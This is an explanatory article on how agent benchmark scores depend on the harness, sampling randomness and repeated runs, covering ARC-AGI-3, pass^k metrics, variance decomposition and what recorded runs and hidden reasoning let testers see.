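The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels: the Standard harness at maximum effort and the adapter at high effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels with the Standard harness, but by only three with the adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

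If "none" in the bottom row means that the model does no private reasoning, it has no reasoning to retain, so retained reasoning can't explain that row's 61.5-point gap. Most of the gap would have to come from how the adapter preserves the game's history. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately, so this is an inference.

The adapter also cost less to run at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

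ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run for each score, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Chance may be why Astra did worse with low effort than with none under the Standard harness, but it is very unlikely to produce gaps of 36 points or more, all in the same direction, at six effort levels.

Newer models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, from December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and was the first model to score 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

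With the adapter, the OpenAI and Google models now score so close to 100% that their results barely differ, while the Standard harness still separates them by more than 20 points. The Standard harness also shows how much better models have become at managing their own notes. OpenAI's scores on it rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless ARC Prize changed the harness substantially in between, most of this rise must come from the models, which is evidence that the harness alone doesn't determine what an agent remembers.

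### Less to see at the higher score

With the Standard harness, everything that passes from one turn to the next is text that ARC Prize can read. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. Other notes list what each control does or give a planned sequence of moves. A reader can compare such a note with the screen to check whether the agent understood the game correctly.

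With the adapter, ARC Prize can replay every move but can't see the reasoning retained between moves. An agent could hold a false belief about a game for 50 turns, and the moves alone might not reveal it. Earlier in the year, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's staff had reviewed 160 replays with the model's reasoning beside each action. They could study how a model arrived at its mistakes, even though both models scored under 1%.

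The visible notes are also only a partial account of the agent's thinking, because the model chooses what to write down and can act for reasons it never records. But an outsider could restart the game at turn 50 with the same notes and recent history, while nobody outside OpenAI can restore a hidden reasoning state.

### A common interface or each company's own settings

ARC Prize gives two reasons for the Standard harness. A shared interface lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also believes that an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with only this interface. If part of intelligence is managing your own notes, a harness that manages them for the model hides a weakness that the benchmark should expose.

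OpenAI replies that its models never work this way in practice. It trains them to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, as do ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. OpenAI recommends evaluating its models with the same settings as its products, and says that generic harnesses had produced surprisingly low scores for its models before.

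OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. A common interface applies the same rules to every model, but it hurts a model that relies on retained reasoning more than one that writes everything down. Gemini 4 Argon lost 48 points without the adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30, so the restriction doesn't affect all models equally.

Letting every company choose its own settings has the opposite problem, because a harness can contain part of the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he considers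 acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

It's not always easy to tell which side of that line a harness is on. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, according to its developers. A toolkit is a general product, but its users can adapt it to a particular game format. The two scores also probably come from different games, because outside developers can access only the public ones. The Decoder's headline has a similar weakness, because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's 30.2% was an official leaderboard score.

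ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses and labels them separately. It keeps a third kind of test apart from both. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and in a maze game it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize describes the outcome as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This result shouldn't be compared with the human baseline, because the human players couldn't run code.

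### Running every model with every harness

The ARC-AGI-3 results come from a few models and two main harnesses. To find out whether a good harness helps all models equally, researchers have to run every model with every harness on the same tasks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three models under four harnesses on 739 tasks from six benchmarks. They scheduled four attempts for each combination, or 35,472 in total. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, was tested only on the four benchmarks that don't require images. All harnesses had the same tool permissions and resource budgets but kept their own prompts, memory management and stopping rules. The table shows average scores on two of the benchmarks: SWE-bench-45, where agents repair software, and LOCA-Bench, where they have to plan with a very long context.

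| Benchmark | Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| SWE-bench-45 | Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| SWE-bench-45 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| LOCA-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
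| LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

On the software tasks, DeepSeek beats MiniMax with Codex CLI, but with OpenCode, MiniMax scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek. A tester who used only one of these harnesses would name the wrong model for users of the other. For Kimi, Codex CLI is the worst harness on SWE-bench-45 but the best on LOCA-Bench, so how well it works with a model can also depend on the benchmark.

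Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run ended normally and left a result the evaluator could score, right or wrong. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi with Codex CLI did so in every run but scored only 12.0. With DeepAgents, it did so in just 53% of runs but scored 58.7. The Pi CLI runs also scored about 12. In 40.5% of them, the model's reasoning described an action it was about to take, but its reply contained none. This fault explains little of the low score, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

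### How much of a score is the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a way to divide up the differences in a table like this one. For a set of models and harnesses,

total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The variance between models is calculated from each model's average score over all harnesses, and the variance between harnesses from each harness's average score over all models. The interaction is the remaining part of a score, which depends on how well a particular model and harness suit each other. A ranking of models holds for all harnesses only if the interaction is small compared with the differences between models.

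They argue that for long tasks and models of comparable ability, the harness and its interaction with the model together usually affect scores more than the model itself does. Applying their formula to the 16 average scores that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report for each of four benchmarks gives mixed results.

| Benchmark | Share due to the model | Share due to the harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
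| LOCA-Bench (planning with long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| VitaBench (conversations and service tools) | 86% | 3% | 11% |

The claim holds for the first two benchmarks and fails for the other two. LOCA-Bench has the largest harness share, which makes sense because its tasks depend on how the harness handles a long history. The interaction includes chance differences between runs, so its true share is somewhat smaller. Qwen has the lowest average of the four models on all four benchmarks, which raises the share due to the model. A set of more similar models would support the claim better.

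Zhang, Xu and colleagues' evidence includes results from SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they all used the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when testers replaced that harness with Anthropic's Claude Code. In other cases, developers improved a harness and then reported the gain. Those cases show how much a harness can matter, but not how much two ordinary harnesses differ, because developers rarely publish changes that made no difference.

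Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoided that selection by analysing all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs of 54 models and 13 harnesses. Their pooled analysis found it about equally likely that models or harnesses differ more overall. However, they estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in *which* tasks they help to solve. With a different harness, an agent may solve ten tasks it had failed and fail ten it had solved, leaving its total unchanged.

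They also measured *inter-scaffold reliability*, or how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, scored 0.852, while Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, scored only 0.151. These figures are imprecise because each benchmark had just two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, and some of its disagreement may come from pages that changed between runs.

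A low value is not something a benchmark's designers can fix with more tasks. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + interaction ÷ number of harnesses)

Suppose the variance between models equals the variance from the model-harness interaction. With one harness, reliability can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks the designers add. With four harnesses, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues calculate that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The increase would be no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

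Adding different benchmarks is more useful. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that adding benchmarks helps, because each new one brings its own harness. The two positions are compatible. Using several benchmarks averages out a model's advantage on any one of them, but if a model suits one harness better, that advantage remains until testers try other harnesses.

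### The same pass rate at a different price

Harnesses can also differ greatly even when their scores are similar. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates were within eight percentage points of each other, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
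|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 |

"Tokens per solved task" is the total number of tokens, including those from failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. On this measure, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose with either model. Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of harness can affect cost far more than it affects the pass rate.

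The 40-fold figure should be treated with caution because each harness counted its own tokens. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK reported the sum of prompt, reply and cached tokens, whereas Goose reported only a total. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it compares totals. But Goose's total for Qwen is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with roughly 26,000 for OpenCode. Coding agents normally resend their instructions and history on every turn, which should take far more than 750 tokens, so Goose's count may leave something out. Between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which counted tokens in the same way, the gap is 1.4-fold for Qwen and 1.8-fold for MiniMax.

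Other evidence suggests that large gaps occur between harnesses. Vats and Golev cite an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which the model used 65 times as many input tokens with one harness as with another, while the scores differed by 5.7 points.

OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK got the same score with Qwen, each solving half the tasks, but they failed in different ways. OpenCode never submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and its failed runs mostly got stuck or ran out of time. OpenHands-SDK submitted six wrong solutions and used up its turns in six other runs. A supervisor would therefore have to check OpenHands-SDK's finished work more carefully.

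### When to measure the model and when the pair

Whether the harness distorts a score depends on what the tester wants to know. A company buying a coding agent should test the model and harness together, because it will use them together. If Codex CLI suits one model particularly well, the company will benefit from that, so the score should include it. Benchmarks can rank these pairs reliably. On nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model-harness pairs, compared with only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models.

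A developer choosing a model for an existing harness should test all the candidates in that harness. The ranking may not hold in other harnesses, but the developer only needs it to hold in this one.

To show that one model is more capable than another regardless of the software around it, evaluators need to test both under several harnesses. A ranking from one common harness, such as ARC Prize's Standard harness, is fair in that every model faces the same interface, but it describes the models only under that interface. If the ranking reverses under another reasonable harness, evaluators should conclude that neither model is better overall.

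Someone may also want to know the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it could carry out a dangerous task. A low score is weak evidence of a model's limits, because the harness may have kept the model from using its full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was a correct measurement under the Standard harness, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do in these games with its memory intact. For this purpose, the best score from any realistic harness is more informative than an average, though it is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

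### Why testers should disclose the harness

Readers can't tell which of these questions a score answers unless they know the harness. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't name the harness in that sentence. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra the adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

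Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider two protocols valid for comparing models. In a *locked* protocol, all models use one specified harness, which gives a clear ranking for that harness. In a *factorial* protocol, testers run several models with several harnesses and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, along with how often two models swap ranks. The factorial protocol supports broader conclusions but needs more runs, with four models and four harnesses requiring 16 sets instead of four. Both protocols depend on a published description of how the harness builds prompts, handles tool calls, checks outputs and decides to stop.

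Scores alone also don't show differences in token use and waiting time, so Vats and Golev recommend that leaderboards list pairs of models and harnesses and report both measures beside the pass rate. Such reports would be most useful if everyone counted tokens the same way, but their study shows that people don't yet do so.

Testers can't fully disclose a harness when part of it runs on a company's servers. Another tester can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, but can't read the hidden reasoning state that Astra carried from one turn to the next. If OpenAI changed how its compaction works, a later test with the same settings and label could still leave the model with different information from earlier turns.

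## Why repeated runs differ and how to measure consistency

A tester who runs the model, the whole harness and a resettable environment on their own machines can still get different results from two runs of the same task. Some of the variation comes from random choices made as the model generates text, and some from the computers that run the model. The rest comes from whatever responds to the agent, such as tools and simulated customers.

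### Random choices between tokens

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*

*T* is the *temperature*. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token, and a high one gives the others a better chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next steps.

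| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then draws one of these at random. Computers normally use a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the prompt, the model and the arithmetic are also identical, the same seed gives the same text. Some commercial services accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these services may promise only a best effort to reproduce the output.

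### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. The text should be the same every time if the scores don't change. In practice, the scores vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real models use more precise numbers, but they do billions of such additions, and the order still affects the last digits.

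Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes their order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a model's scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly tied. People often blame the graphics chip instead, because its parallel processors might finish in a different order each time, but the 2025 paper rejects this explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same numbers each time.

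Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines whose results depended on batch size with ones that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

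Repeatable text takes longer to produce. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new routines. That is a 61.5% increase in time and a drop in throughput of about 38%, although *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% as the loss of throughput. According to the same paper, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text the fast way, then checks it and redoes it where necessary, but only for requests that must be repeatable.

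LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls changes in the order of additions the largest source of this variation. Fixing the order removes that source, but others remain. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type of chip, the number of chips and the numerical precision also affected models' answers and accuracy at temperature zero.

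Some models don't allow temperature zero. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) requested it for every model they tested in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, but GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 don't accept the setting, so both ran at their providers' defaults.

The effect on agents' scores can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two harnesses on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated the whole benchmark ten times at each model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 runs.

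| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean score | Lowest and highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% |

Across all twelve combinations, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after could easily see a three-point "gain" from a change that did nothing. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores any steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Testers who choose it for reproducibility may therefore make the agent worse without making its results more consistent.

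### Updates, simulated users and timing

Unannounced model updates can make runs from different dates differ. Even on the same day, two providers can serve the same model differently. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B from two providers, one of which ran it at 16-bit precision and the other at 8-bit. The difference in precision didn't affect their conclusion, because the model scored zero on the task with both providers.

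Simulated customers, such as those in τ-bench, also vary between runs. A customer may give the order number in its first reply in one run and in its third in another, so the agent has to make decisions with different information.

Timing can make runs differ when the harness or the environment has a deadline. If a tool takes 29 seconds in one run and 31 in the next, and the limit is 30 seconds, the agent gets a result in the first run and an error message in the second. Bjarnason and colleagues name tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation, but their experiment doesn't separate these from differences in the model's text.

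### How one early difference spreads

A few different tokens can change an agent's action, whereas in a chat, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are equally good answers. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another.

In the notation used earlier, suppose two runs are identical up to step *t* and then take different actions *a*ₜ and *a*′ₜ. Even in a deterministic environment, T(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and T(*s*ₜ, *a*′ₜ) are usually different states. The agents then receive different observations, the harness stores different memories, and the model chooses its next action from a different prompt. Even if the model always gave the same response to the same prompt, that would not make the two runs converge again.

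Long runs have many chances to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs averaged about 31 tool calls. If each call had a 2% chance of differing from its counterpart in another run, about 53% of pairs of runs would still match after 31 calls. Real runs usually diverge much sooner, often within the first few percent of their tokens.

Runs that diverge can still get the same result, since there may be several ways to succeed, but sometimes a single decision determines the outcome. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on a task that required it to collect records from a paged data service and remove duplicates. The generated data could vary between runs, so these were not exact repeats. Every run began by mistakenly requesting page 0, although the service's pages start at 1. In 14 runs the agent eventually tried page 1, and all 14 solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the rejected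 request four to nine times and then submitted no data. GPT-4o's average score of about one half on this task doesn't show that each run either solved the task or submitted nothing.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the same pattern in tasks that span several applications. Small differences in decisions, such as which application to open first, led to different trajectories, and one run earned no points. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen model each scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen's other scores varied so much that its best score was a poor predictor of its next one.

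### At least one success or nothing but successes

τ-bench's *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* runs succeed, has a more lenient counterpart in *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of them does. With *k* = 1, both are the ordinary success rate.

pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful run, as when a programmer has reliable tests and can discard code that fails them. For an agent that issues refunds, pass^k matters more, because a correct refund in the fourth attempt doesn't undo three wrong ones.

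If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. Nobody knows *p*, so testers run the task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and consider every possible group of *k* runs out of the *n*:

- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures. The second gives the share that contain only successes.

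Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of those runs. Every group of four includes at least one success, because only two runs failed, so pass@4 is 1. Only C(6, 4) = 15 groups consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. A tester could therefore report either 100% or 21% from the same eight runs, depending on the metric.

Putting 6/8 directly into *p*ᵏ would give 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, but this method overestimates on average. The group formulas avoid this bias because any four of the eight runs are as good a sample of four runs as any other. They still give estimates, however. For example, if the agent's true success rate is 75%, all four runs fail about once in 256 tries, so the true pass@4 is slightly below 1.

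For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the measure for each task and then average the results, because the average success rate alone doesn't determine either measure. For example, an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has the same 50% success rate as an agent with a 50% chance on every task. But the first agent has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%, while the second has a pass@4 of about 94% and a pass^4 of about 6%.

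### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Microsoft built its ThinkingBox test system around such repeated runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to run models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The simulated guest reveals the booking number only if the agent asks for it. The agent passes only if the booking record contains the request and the support ticket has the right status, whatever the agent told the guest. It can make its checks and changes in any order, but extra changes count against it. A judging model also checks whether the agent warned the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. Every attempt starts with new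 server processes and the same records.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 25.25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 perform about equally well on a single attempt, but Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on only 128. GPT-5.4 passed at least once on 462 tasks, a pass@20 of 91.12%, so it can finish most of the tasks that it doesn't finish reliably.

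Opus 5's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It passed all 20 attempts on 47.53% of tasks, but would have done so on only about 0.03% if it had a 66.5% chance of passing each attempt on every task. A company could plan around this pattern more easily than around random failures, for example by sending the unreliable types of request to a person.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer's replies, because pass^20 measures the agent and the customer together. Li and colleagues used two language models to check whether 19,390 of these replies were consistent with the facts in the task. People who reviewed a sample mostly agreed when the models marked a reply as consistent, but much less often when the models marked one as inconsistent, so it remains unclear how often the customer misled the agent.

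### Other tasks or another run

A score can be uncertain for two reasons. The agent might have done better or worse on a different set of tasks, and some outcomes would change if the tester reran the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total variance.

Suppose an agent solves half of OSWorld's 369 tasks in one run, and the tester treats the tasks as a random sample of desktop work. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 369), or 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±5 points. If a rerun would give the same result on every task, this margin comes entirely from the choice of tasks. If some results would change, the margin also includes variation between runs, because each result comes from a single run.

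For reruns of the same tasks, let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task *i* and *N* the number of tasks. If the runs are independent,

variance of the score = the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all tasks ÷ *N*²

A task that the agent always or never solves adds no variation to its score between runs, while a task it has a 50% chance of solving adds the most. Agents with the same 50% score can therefore differ greatly in how stable that score is.

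| Chance of solving each task | Margin for a rerun | Margin from the choice of tasks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | ±5.1 | 0 | ±5.1 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the other half | ±3.1 | ±4.1 | ±5.1 |
| 100% on half, 0% on the other half | 0 | ±5.1 | ±5.1 |

The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so 3.1 and 4.1 give 5.1. Running every task ten times would reduce the second agent's rerun margin from 3.1 to about 1 point, but the combined margin would fall only to 4.2. Someone who wants to predict performance on other desktop work therefore gains more from adding new tasks than from rerunning the same ones.

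The reverse holds when a developer compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both versions, so comparing them task by task cancels much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It doesn't cancel the variation between reruns, but repeating the runs reduces that variation's effect on the average. For small improvements, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected gain.

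Repeats can also make a score look more certain than it is. Opus 5's ThinkingBox score comes from 10,140 runs, with 20 attempts at each task. Repeated attempts at one hotel booking provide little information about other bookings, so Li and colleagues resample whole tasks and keep each task's attempts together. This gives a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with about 0.5 if the runs were treated as independent tasks. WebArena has a similar problem in a single run, because tasks from the same template may succeed or fail together.

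Leaderboards rarely include the repeated runs needed for these calculations. Hardy and colleagues had too few for the same model, harness and task to separate rerun variation from the effects of particular combinations.

### A harness effect close to the noise

In a small comparison, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks with the benchmark's four included harnesses, once per combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the customer in every run.

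| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. The team then reran Sonnet with the tool-calling harness without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now passed. That increase is half the size of the largest harness effect.

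The harness effect on GPT-4o isn't statistically convincing on its own. Between its best and worst harness, six tasks changed in one direction and two in the other. If the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. All three models did worst with the react harness, which is more suggestive. The noise figure is also rough because it comes from a single rerun, and another might have changed no tasks or five. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues therefore present the results as estimates. The larger comparisons with four attempts per task are much better evidence that harnesses matter.

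### Identical results, identical actions

High consistency can also mislead. On their data-collection benchmark, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that seven models produced byte-identical submissions under the original harness. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, so the models had almost nothing to decide. When the models had to do that work themselves, their scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

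Even when the model makes every decision, it can take the same actions for different reasons. In the invoice example, the agent could open all three invoices in a third run, as it did in the checking run, but then ignore them and copy February's $4,310. Its clicks and keystrokes would match those of the checking run exactly. Both runs would pass, and an action-by-action comparison would rate them perfectly consistent. But the total would depend on the invoices in one run and on February's figure in the other, and you couldn't tell from the list of actions which was which.

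## What recorded runs and step-by-step grading reveal

Testers can record more than a list of actions. How much they can learn about a run afterwards depends on which parts they kept.

| Record | Question it can answer | Use in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | What did the agent do, and what was on the screen? | shows whether it opened the invoices |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Did a tool fail or return something incomplete? | shows whether an invoice came back blank |
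| Prompts as the harness assembled them | What information did the model have at each step? | shows whether all three amounts were still in the prompt when the model chose the total |
| Visible reasoning | How did the model explain its choice? | may contain the addition |
| Withheld reasoning | What else did the model work out before acting? | no use to the tester, who can't read it |

Testers need the assembled prompt because the harness may have shortened or dropped earlier steps. If an invoice amount was no longer in the prompt, the model can't have read it there. Common logging tools don't always save the full prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a standard for recording what software does, recommends storing the number of tokens in each model call but makes storing the messages optional. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation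 software, the record of a model call includes the input messages, tools, settings and output, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. But to save storage, Inspect keeps the raw request to the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the tester changes a setting described in UK AISI's *Eval Logs*.

An agent's visible reasoning can reveal that it succeeded while misunderstanding the task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions. The moves looked like a clean win, but the reasoning showed that the model falsely believed clicking teleported the active character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard tests, so ARC Prize ran it separately in an "analysis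 mode" that drew out more explanation. Those explanations therefore come from different runs than the official score.

OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold their models' full reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that any reasoning text developers see is a summary by a different model. Recent Claude models omit even the summary unless the developer requests it. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. OpenAI also supplies encrypted reasoning, along with a count of the tokens it took. Developers can send the encrypted text back so that the model continues from its earlier reasoning, but they can't read it. The hidden reasoning state in the ARC-AGI-3 tests was of this kind. A prompt log is therefore incomplete too, because an amount that has disappeared from the readable prompt may survive in the encrypted part.

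Open models avoid this problem. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises people who host its open gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning by default, which OpenAI's own hosted models don't do.

### Grading every step in OSWorld-Pro

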